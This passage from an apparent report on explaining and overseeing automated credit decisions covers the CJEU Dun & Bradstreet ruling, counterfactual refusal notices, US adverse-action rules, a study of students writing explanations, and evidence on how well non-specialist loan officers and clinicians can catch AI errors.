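How well a language model reviews text depends on the task. Arcuschin and colleagues used one to judge whether a text cited a given characteristic as a reason, and compared it with two people on 100 samples. The model matched their agreed answer 84% of the time, and the best models tested reached 90%. Priest's results were less reassuring because they depended heavily on which model did the review. Two language models checked the same rewritten complaints for changes of fact that could affect the decision, and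 one flagged 3.3% of them while the other flagged 11.7%.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of the developers surveyed said they check whether AI comments on code are valid, but 79% also use AI to understand the changes or guide their review. Some of them may therefore be checking an AI system's comments against a summary from the same system or another one. A second AI reviewer helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which is likely if both run on the same model.

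A person can usually check a specific fault that an AI reviewer reports. If the reviewer reports that the system refuses everyone with a blank income field, an analyst can test this by submitting one such application. "No problems found" is harder to verify because it gives the analyst no specific claim to test. AI reviewers are therefore much more useful for finding faults than for giving final approval.

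Before relying on an AI reviewer's approval, the bank has to measure how often the reviewer misses faults. Priest planned for this by including 100 texts with deliberate changes of fact, and would accept an AI checker only if it flagged at least 80. A bank could do the same with planted errors in code or case files. It should also have a person reread a random sample of the changes the reviewer approved. If the person finds no fault in 90 sampled changes, the bank can be about 99% confident that fewer than 5% of all approved changes are faulty. This assumes the person would recognise a fault without asking the AI.

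## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A refused applicant cannot run test cases or read the code, so she depends on what the company tells her. In a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month, the EU's Court of Justice had to decide how much a company must tell the applicant.

### A refused phone contract

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian phone operator had refused a contract to a customer, known as CK, because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked the agency about her score, it sent her one that indicated very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

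Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The agency claimed trade secrecy, went to court and lost in 2019. It still disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough. She challenged that decision, and the administrative court in Vienna concluded that only an expert could work out what the agency still had to disclose. The court appointed one, then asked the Court of Justice how far the right to this information extends.

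The Court did not go through the expert's list item by item, but its judgment bears on each entry:

| What the expert wanted CK to receive | What the Court held |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. She can check their accuracy under the general right of access |
| The mathematical formula for the score | A complex formula alone is not a sufficient explanation, and the GDPR does not necessarily require the full algorithm |
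| The value she received for each factor | No specific ruling. The agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | No specific ruling. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result |
| Other people's scores under the same rule, from six months before hers to six months after | If the agency considers them protected, it must give them to an authority or court, which decides what she may see |

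The words "actually applied" matter most for CK because they require the agency to explain how it arrived at the bad result and why that result differed from the good one it sent her. Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services industry that a general description would probably not be enough and that the information must address the individual case.

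The explanation also has to be concise and easy to understand. The Court held that neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and that a company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The expert's list would have let a statistician check the score, but CK might have found it useless on its own.

### Who chooses the "what if"

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK to what extent different data about her would have changed the result. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, calls this a good method. Such an explanation is short and specific to the individual case, and a company can produce one for any model it can run.

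The law and finance professors Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, are less happy with counterfactual explanations. A model usually allows many counterfactuals, and only the company can generate them, so it can choose the ones that make its decisions look best. In the three-factor loan example, a bank could mention the applicant's debt and leave out her short credit history, though a change in either would have reversed the refusal. Without access to the model, she could not detect the omission. Langenbucher and Bauer therefore want a neutral body, probably a public one, to examine models directly and produce standardised explanations.

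They also object that the Court denied consumers the formula, which an expert working for consumers could have translated or used in litigation. This reads slightly too much into the judgment, which held that a formula is not a sufficient explanation but did not rule out disclosing one. They are probably right in practice, though, because a company that can satisfy the law with two plain sentences has little reason to hand over its formula as well.

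### When the company claims a trade secret

Austrian law used to deny access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims information is secret must now give it to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person may see.

The official who receives the file must first decide whether it contains a trade secret. Under the EU definition, a trade secret is information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and whose holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Every lender counts missed payments, so that feature is hardly a secret, but the exact number of points a lender assigns to them might be. Someone who does not know how credit scoring normally works would struggle to tell the difference.

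The official should then check that the explanation is true by running CK's data through the version of the model that scored her. The last technical question is whether a rival could reconstruct the model from what CK receives. Langenbucher and Bauer think this is typically impossible with explanations of single results. That is a fair assumption for a model made of several hundred decision trees, but a points table is easier to copy. If a bank tells one applicant what she would have scored with two, one and no missed payments, it reveals three entries in the table.

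A lawyer can weigh CK's interests against the agency's but usually can't do this checking. The Vienna court needed an expert even to decide what to ask for. The Court of Justice did not specify what expertise the authority or court must have, and assumed that either could perform the balancing "in full knowledge of the facts".

The route does let people challenge a regulator or company that accepts secrecy too readily. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a 2020 ruling by Hesse's data protection commissioner that the credit agency SCHUFA had disclosed enough. The commissioner accepted SCHUFA's argument that specific weights were commercially sensitive. After the Court's 2025 judgment, a court in Wiesbaden rejected the commissioner's view. The dispute was mainly about the law, so it does not show that the commissioner's staff lacked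 technical skill.

### Which decisions the right covers

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a credit score itself counts as such a decision if a lender or other company draws strongly on it. CK could therefore demand an explanation from the agency as well as from the phone operator.

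The person still needs an actual decision to complain about. In June 2026 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up in 2019. He had first asked the credit agency for his data more than five years before the court's ruling. The data protection authority had ordered the agency to explain the logic, and a lower court upheld the order because the score could have led to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the lower court's ruling because nobody had established that the company had made such a decision about him or how it had affected him. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but the mail-order company holds the evidence of whether it made such a decision.

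Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap because it also covers decisions in which a person took part. If a loan officer refuses an applicant on the basis of a high-risk system's output, the applicant can ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only if the applicant believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law does not already give them the same right.

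*Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual for companies from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), notes that Article 86 has no detailed instructions on what information they must provide. CDBF suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment could help courts interpret the article. If it does, "main elements" would probably mean the reasons that mattered in the particular case.

Article 86 probably has little effect until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems may limit it after that. The text published by the Future of Life Institute exempts operators from the whole Regulation, not only the high-risk requirements, if their systems are already in use when the high-risk rules take effect and the design does not later change significantly. On a literal reading, a private lender that installs a scoring model in 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have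 to give anyone an Article 86 explanation. The GDPR right would still apply to the lender's fully automated refusals.

### Refusal notices in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades, whether a person or an automated system made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The official commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

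The commentary also describes ways to select the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants. Here are both methods for the woman who wanted the roof loan, with invented averages:

| Factor | Her points | Average just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
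| Income | 45 | 44 | 55 |
| Years with employer | 50 | 40 | 42 |
| Debts | 30 | 33 | 42 |
| Missed payments | 20 | 45 | 52 |

With the first method, her reasons are missed payments (25 points short) and debts (3 points short). The second method adds income (10 points short). Both lists comply, but the reasons depend on the reference group, as Shapley values do. The first list is probably more useful to her because it compares her with people who only just passed.

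The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, published two circulars on how the duty to give reasons applies to AI. In 2022 it told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it warned them not to tick the closest reason on its sample form if that was not the real one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the status of either circular before relying on it. The duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation and does not depend on the circulars.

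States can also act. In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over its use of AI in lending. The allegations included faulty refusal notices and a failure to test for bias. The settlement does not prove the allegations, but it gives lenders a reason to check their notices even when federal regulators show less interest.

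If a lender used a credit report, another federal law requires the lender to state in the refusal notice which agency supplied the report and that the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors. This information isn't about the model, but it may be the most useful part of the notice for someone whose credit file contains another person's debts.

### 194 people try to write explanations

All these rules rely on somebody at the company being able to write an explanation that a layperson understands. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 194 students on a graduate course in machine learning and software engineering. Counting internships and research, 63% of the students on the course had experience in data science and 51% in software engineering. The course had given them 160 minutes of lectures on explainability and transparency,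 two readings and an 80-minute practical session.

The task took about eight hours. Participants wrote explanations for a hypothetical low-cost device that nurses or volunteers would use to screen people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The device graded photographs of the eye from 0 (no disease) to 4 (severe). Each participant wrote a general account of the system and an explanation of one patient's result.

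In the first experiment, 124 participants each received one of six versions of a policy. Three versions contained only a sentence from a White House document on AI that called for plain-language documentation. The other three added a detailed list, including the system's limits, the personal data used and a way to report harm. At each length, one version gave human-AI collaboration as its purpose, one gave the dignity of individuals, and one gave no purpose. Participants assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grades.

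Neither the length nor the purpose made much difference. Participants in every group tended to report the model's accuracy, which only the long versions required, and rarely named the organisation responsible, which every version required, so they seem to have written what they would have written anyway. But the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect. With 67 people on the short versions and 57 on the long ones, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 25 percentage points, assuming about half of the participants met a given requirement.

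A second experiment, with 70 students in another semester, made compliance part of the grade. Everyone received the long policy, and the instructions specified a handbook for nurses and a handout for patients. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, but only 33 participants gave a proper way to report misuse or harm, and only 14 identified the personal data used. The grading left out the duty to name the responsible organisation, and compliance with that duty did not improve, which suggests the grading caused the other gains. Telling participants who their readers were may also have helped, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

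The explanations themselves hardly improved. Nahar and colleagues report the faults as percentages, which correspond to these counts for the second experiment (those marked "about" come from figures for both experiments together):

| Fault | Patient handouts, of 70 | Nurse handbooks, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Even experts could not interpret it, or it was technically wrong | about 5 | 9 |
| Readers would need to know machine learning | 60 | 59 |
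| Patients would need medical knowledge | about 18 | Not assessed |
| It described the model but not its place in the patient's care | 55 | 17 |

One participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels in the photograph as a list of numbers. Another produced a chart that attributed the result to "image_embedding_973", an internal variable with no meaning for a patient. More often, participants highlighted areas of the eye without explaining what the highlighting meant, or used technical terms such as "confusion matrix". Of these faults, enforcement significantly reduced only the use of technical terms, mainly in the handbooks, perhaps because participants had to consider possible harms to get the marks.

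Participants also misjudged their own work, often claiming to comply when they plainly had not. But many admitted they could not meet the policy's requirement for language at an eighth-grade level (age 13 to 14). Only four explanations for patients met it, and no participant met it in both documents.

That target may be partly to blame. One handout that the researchers praised told the patient the diagnosis, what it could lead to and that they should see an eye specialist urgently. Those three sentences score at about an eleventh-grade level on the standard formula, largely because "proliferative diabetic retinopathy" has 14 syllables. A company that strictly enforced the target would have rejected one of the best explanations in the study.

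Nahar and colleagues judged for themselves what patients and nurses would understand, after interviews with patients and medical professionals, but did not show them the explanations. Two raters agreed almost perfectly, so the counts are consistent, but they may not match what patients would have understood from the handouts. The participants also had no access to patients or clinicians, whereas a company's developers might. Still, few patients would likely have understood the SHAP values of a row of pixels. A few participants wrote good explanations after the same training, so the task is possible, but a company should not expect its developers to manage it just because a policy requires it.

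### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Even a clear explanation may not tell the reader whether the decision was wrong. A feature attribution divides the model's score among its inputs, whether or not the score is right. Suppose the two missed payments belong to another woman with the same name. The attribution would still assign them the same points and still be an accurate account of the model. To find the error, somebody has to compare the model's inputs or output with something outside the model, such as a bank statement or what later happened to the loan.

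This argument is correct and is a good reason not to use attributions as proof that a system works. It is a weaker objection to refusal notices, because the reader often knows things the bank does not, such as whether she missed the payments. The Court of Justice based the GDPR right on people's need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can give their point of view or contest it. BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to serve the same purpose.

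What she needs depends on what went wrong:

| What is wrong | What would help her notice or contest it |
|---|---|
| The missed payments belong to someone else | The account, the dates and the source of the record |
| The bank used an outdated cut-off | Her score, the cut-off and the date it took effect |
| She missed the payments because she was in hospital | The reason for the refusal, and a person who can change it |
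| The model overestimates the risk for people like her | Nothing in her own file, because it takes the results of many borrowers to show this |

A bar chart labelled "payment history" would help with almost none of these. The last fault is for validators and auditors to deal with, and a refusal notice cannot replace their work.

Some inputs are also hard for the applicant to correct, such as a general economic statistic that the agency applies to thousands of people. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) reports that Austria's Supreme Administrative Court does not consider such statistics personal data, so people cannot demand them under the general right of access. The court left open whether an agency must disclose them when it explains its logic. An applicant who learns that such a figure counted against her can argue that the agency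 should not have used it, but she cannot use her own records to show that it is wrong.

### Writing the notice

A bank could draft its notices in the following order.

1. A case handler retrieves the stored application, score, cut-off and model version, and establishes whether a person took part in the decision.
2. An analyst selects up to four reasons by a method that the bank has fixed in advance, so that nobody can choose a flattering one for a particular case.
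3. The analyst changes each of those inputs in the stored model, alone and together, and records which changes would have altered the outcome. If several would have, the notice includes the one that is easiest for the applicant.
4. A writer who deals with customers replaces each feature with the facts behind it, including dates and sources, and adds the name of someone who can correct the data and reverse the decision.
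5. A colleague compares the draft with the record.

The evidence for this procedure is indirect. It follows from the faults described above, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The notices below are for the roof loan, with invented details. The first is bad:

> Your application scored below the minimum required by our credit scoring system. The system uses logistic regression and undergoes regular independent validation. The principal factors were PAY_HIST_24M and DTI_RATIO. We cannot provide further information for reasons of commercial confidentiality.

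Everything in it may be true. But the applicant cannot tell which payments the bank means, whether a person looked at her case or what she can do next. The second notice uses the same record:

> On 3 March 2026 we refused your application for a €10,000 loan. A computer program made this decision, and nobody on our staff looked at your application. You scored 145 points, and you needed 160 for a loan officer to consider it. The main reason is two missed payments on your credit card, in June 2024 and September 2025. This information came from the credit agency named below. With one missed payment you would have scored 165, and a loan officer would have decided. With none you would have scored 185, and we would have offered you a loan. Your other debts also lowered your score, but paying them off would not have been enough. If you did not miss these payments, or there was a reason such as illness,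 you can contact Anna Berger at the number below. She can correct our records, look at your application again and change the decision. You can also ask her for a copy of the data we used, or complain to the data protection authority. The missed payment from June 2024 stops counting in June 2026. If nothing else changes, you would then score 165. We may change our rules before then, so we cannot promise this result.

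Before using the template, the bank should show it to a dozen people outside the bank and ask what they would do if the June payment were not theirs. If several of them would start paying off their debts instead of phoning Anna Berger, the template needs rewriting.

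## Oversight by people who are not specialists

Anna Berger, the contact in the second notice, can review a refused application and change the decision. The loan officers who handle scores from 160 to 175 make a similar judgement earlier, in about four minutes per case. They know lending but are not specialists in statistics or AI. If the bank relies on them to oversee its scoring system, EU law requires a good deal of them.

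### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular situation, and stop the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence and give them the necessary support. Lenders must also describe their oversight measures in an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. None of these articles specifies what share of errors overseers must catch.

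In July 2026 the EU legislature softened Article 4, the general duty on AI literacy, so there is no guaranteed minimum for what a loan officer knows about AI. According to the amending regulation's preamble, the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones in particular. The officer must still have the "necessary" competence to oversee the system. The European Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which could clarify what "necessary" means.

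California uses the reviewer's competence to decide whether its rules apply at all. The state's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 that require businesses to give notice of automated decision-making, offer an opt-out in many cases and explain the logic on request. For significant decisions, such as those about loans and jobs, businesses must comply from January 2027. The duties cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output without "human involvement". The regulations define that term:

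| | AI Act, Article 14 | California's "human involvement" |
|---|---|---|
| The output | Interpret it correctly | Know how to interpret it and use it to decide |
| The system's limits | Understand them and watch for anomalies | No requirement |
| Automation bias | Stay aware of it | No requirement |
| Other information | No requirement | Review and analyse whatever is relevant to the decision |
| Power | Reverse the output or stop the system | Make or change the decision |
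| If the reviewer is competent | The company meets one of its duties | The duties for automated decisions do not apply |

California's rule better describes what checking a single case involves, because a reviewer who looks only at the output has little to check it against. But the rule gives businesses a reason to overstate what their reviewers know. If a lender claims that its officers analyse every score, an applicant can't tell whether they do.

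### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested oversight on the kind of staff these rules concern. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. They had already asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which each person received money and chose how much to give back. The professionals acted as employers or lenders. In each of 12 rounds they chose between two members of this earlier group, and their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

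About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from a model that predicted performance, along with a plus or minus sign for each characteristic, derived from LIME. The "generic" version of the model used gender and nationality, and the "fair" version did not. The researchers told people given the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. This was also obvious from the screen, which showed plus signs for men and minus signs for women.

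The warning made little difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair model showed no preference for either sex, and those who used the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet even when the model graded one applicant two steps above the other, these participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The two can evidently occur together, because a model that people mostly ignore can still shift their choices enough to change who gets the job.

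The experiment is weaker evidence that the professionals *could not* correct the generic model. They earned more if they picked good performers, and the generic model was more accurate than the other (92% against 85% in the banking task, though the researchers had no separate test data). Some participants may have understood the bias and followed the model anyway to earn more. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI.

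A trial with hospital clinicians is a cleaner test because nobody benefited from the wrong advice. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The AI predictions they saw came either from a standard model or from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

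| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11 percentage points, and adding explanations raised it by about 2. That improvement could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial does not rule out a useful effect, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians about 4 points less accurate than with no AI. Their medical knowledge let them diagnose most of these patients unaided, but it was not enough to protect them from the biased model.

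A smaller study found much the same for good advice. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times: alone, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the explanation added, but the second increase was not significant.

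### What makes checking easier

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who check whether a creditor's court papers justify a ruling against a debtor who has not responded. When an AI assistant provided citations, the reviewers' average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88%, and the time they spent on each requirement fell by more than a quarter. They made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, the balance of the debt when the lender wrote it off.

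A citation lets the reviewer check a claim against a source that does not depend on the model. If the assistant reports a last payment in March 2021, the reviewer can check the date in the account statement. This may explain why citations helped where image explanations did not, but the tasks were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

Explanations can also make decisions fairer without making people more critical of the AI. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions, which were significantly fairer when the AI's advice came with a chart of its bias than when it came without one. The chart made the platform harder to use and did not significantly reduce automation bias, though a study this small could easily have missed a moderate reduction.

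Results for counterfactual explanations conflict. The medical imaging review describes an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, in which counterfactuals produced better understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME and another method. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) used loan applications and found that people who saw counterfactuals reported a poorer understanding of the AI's information than people who saw no explanation. Counterfactual images and counterfactual loan files look quite different, so a bank should not assume that a format that worked for medical images will suit its loan officers.

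Effort matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In a bank where an officer approves with one click but has to fill in a form to override, the software itself encourages agreement. (Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference.)

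An overseer has far more to read when checking the work of an agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people do this. When participants had a detailed list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

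### What happens in banks

Hour-long experiments may not show how these tools fare at work. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, held between April and November 2025. One interviewee had shown SHAP charts of a credit model to a business team that was used to regression coefficients. Because "the business would not understand" the charts, the interviewee had to sort the features by hand into those with a linear, inverse or complex effect.

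A manager can learn from that translation whether each feature raises or lowers the score, but not when the score is wrong. The bank's credit card base still grew by 40% after it introduced such models, which suggests that staff can use a model profitably without being able to oversee it.

Another interviewee uses language models to explain Shapley values in plain words. A third warned that such text may have little to do with the input, and insisted on constant manual checking. The checker must understand the original values, so this approach still requires a specialist.

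Evite and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own network and mostly in Europe, and 20 interviews are too few to show how common their findings are. But the findings are consistent with the earlier one that trained data scientists misread the same charts, and loan officers are unlikely to read them better.

### Does the duty exceed the capacity?

Critics of human oversight can build an argument from these results:

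1. Overseers must judge individual outputs.
2. To do that, they must be able to tell when the system is likely to be wrong.
3. Explanations do not reliably tell them.
4. They have no time to work out the right answer independently.
5. So the law asks for something that many overseers cannot do.

Only some overseers have to judge individual outputs. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to reverse an output in any particular situation, but it doesn't say that they must examine every one. A bank might appoint someone to watch approval rates and stop the system if they jump. A loan officer with a referred application, or Anna Berger with a complaint, does have to judge a single case. So does anyone whose review a Californian business relies on to stay outside the state's rules.

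The need to tell good outputs from bad ones is stricter than it looks. Suppose a system with two possible answers is right in a share *p* of cases, and the overseer reverses a share *h* of its wrong outputs and a share *f* of its right ones. Accuracy after the review is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

which is higher than *p* only if

h / f > p / (1 − p)

If a system is right 90% of the time, an overseer improves its accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one. An overseer who catches half of the errors but also reverses 10% of the correct outputs lowers accuracy from 90% to 86%. If they reverse only 3% of the correct outputs, accuracy rises to just over 92%. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. A bank that cares more about wrongful refusals than about bad loans might accept some loss of accuracy to prevent wrongful refusals.

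People often fall short of this standard. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's risk predictions made better predictions than people who did not, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The review also reports that judges in one trial followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the judges deferred to the tool or used good judgement, because it doesn't identify which recommendations they rejected.

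The evidence supports the claim about explanations as long as it keeps the word "reliably". TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, rejects the common assumption that transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight. That rejection is a little too broad, since the bias charts in the parole study made decisions fairer. But no experiment described here shows an explanation that reliably revealed when a prediction was wrong.

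People may not learn from experience when to distrust a system. Researchers who want the AI Act to require tests of human oversight report in The Parliament Magazine that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even over several rounds and with an explanation of the algorithm. Learning is harder for loan officers, who wait a year or more for outcomes and never see how the applicants they refused would have done. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also complained about this lack of feedback.

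An officer with four minutes per case gets through about 105 applications in seven hours. If an independent assessment takes 40 minutes, which seems modest for a loan, the same officer could manage about ten. Evite and colleagues heard of financial crime investigators who must clear cases within one to three days. Employers set these limits, which rule out a full check of every case but still allow full checks of some. A bank could remove the time problem by giving each officer a tenth as many applications, but it would have to pay considerably more in wages or leave many decisions unreviewed.

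The argument is therefore a sound objection to a demanding idea of oversight, in which a non-specialist catches the model's mistakes by looking at its output and an explanation. Whether it is also a sound objection to Article 14 depends on what "necessary" competence turns out to mean.

### Narrower tasks

An overseer can improve a system's decisions without knowing statistics or finding every kind of error. Loan officers can recognise a case that the system was not built for, such as a farmer whose whole income arrives in September, and can notice a fact that the system never received. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 referred applications, and 20 of its 100 mistakes are due to something in the file that it does not use, such as a letter from a hospital. An officer who reverses those 20 outputs, and wrongly reverses 2 correct ones, raises accuracy from 90% to 91.8%. This officer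 catches only a fifth of the errors but is 90 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one.

The other 80 mistakes remain, and the bank has to rely on its validators for any that show up only across many borrowers.

People may need some direction before they take on this narrower role. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people with knowledge of computer science or psychology oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most of them started regrading the tests themselves and comparing the marks. They later proposed focusing on cases where they expected the AI to do badly or a mistake to matter most: unusual answers, tests with zero or full marks, and students who would fail by a few points. This would save time and use what the overseers already know, but the workshops did not measure whether it catches more errors.

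An explanation can serve the same purpose if the officer treats it as a list of facts to check. A participant in *The explanation dialogues* similarly said that customers could use a SHAP chart to see where to ask further questions and contest a decision, even without understanding the explanation.

How good the overseer has to be also depends on which cases they review. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. The formula partly supports this. If the system refers only cases in which it is right 60% of the time, the overseer has to be just over 1.5 times as likely to reverse a wrong output as a right one, instead of nine times. Those cases are probably harder for people too, so the advantage is smaller than it appears.

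If people review only borderline scores, however, they never see the errors that the system makes with high confidence. The woman who wanted the roof loan scored 145, too low for any officer to see her application. If the missed payments had been somebody else's, even the bank's most attentive loan officer would not have caught the mistake. In a discussion of public services, *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on their competence.

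### Training and authority

Training is the obvious remedy, but there is little evidence about how well it works for overseers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping people form accurate expectations of a system's performance, and notes that their first experiences with it strongly shape how they use it later. A bank could therefore start new officers on stored applications, including some where it knows the system's output is wrong. The officers' answers would also let the bank estimate *h* and *f*, and so judge whether their overrides improve the decisions. However, training cannot give officers information that is missing from the file.

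A well-trained officer may achieve nothing without authority. TechDispatch lists as a mistaken assumption that human operators have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the system. An officer may have both on paper and still hesitate if every override slows the queue and prompts questions from a manager. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight an organisational design problem before it is an interface problem. This fits the Joint Research Centre's interviews, in which professionals who saw themselves as representatives of their employer were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. More confidence in statistics would probably not have made them more willing to do so.

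Reviewers with more authority can also act more on their own preferences. The Joint Research Centre's participants were free to override the system, and they used that freedom partly to choose the kinds of applicant they had said they preferred. A bank that encourages its officers to override its model therefore has to check which applicants the overrides affect.

### Regulators' doubts in 2026

If individual overseers are this unreliable, responsibility could rest with the institution instead. In May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested that overall accountability matters more than a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in the decision process. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding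 the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which presents the Joint Research Centre's study to policymakers, also calls for a shift from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases.

According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), banks and insurers at three meetings in late 2025 said that AI agents challenge the whole idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. Their argument is reasonable for agents that take many steps a minute, but the firms would also save money if regulators stopped expecting people to review decisions.

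In The Business Times' *Bank CEOs' AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*, Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority, said that when banks use AI to assess credit, people should check the results at numerous points along the chain, not only at the end. She also said that more complex models need more human control, though these are the hardest for people to check. Banks may also have fewer staff to do the checking, since HSBC was considering about 20,000 job cuts on the assumption that AI would shrink its middle and back offices.

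Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in October Britain's Financial Conduct Authority called for human oversight and for senior managers who are personally responsible for AI systems. It also describes a survey by the authority and the Bank of England in which 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. These firms mostly used the agents to support decisions that people make and carry out, so individual reviewers still matter even in firms that use the newest systems.

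Personal responsibility gives a senior manager a strong reason to pay for validation and to ask what the overseers catch. But the manager will never see the application for the roof loan. If that application contains somebody else's missed payments, the applicant still needs Anna Berger to change the decision, which she can do, if the bank lets her, without knowing how the model works.

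## Matching the duties to the expertise available

Anna Berger can correct a refusal if she knows lending and has the authority to change decisions. Someone else, who can run the stored model and interpret the results, has to choose the reasons for the notice that carries her name. An organisation that treats both jobs as "AI expertise" may hire a data scientist when it needs to give a case handler more authority, or send loan officers on a statistics course when it needs a validator.

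### Finding the gaps

An organisation can check whether it is able to meet its duties in five steps.

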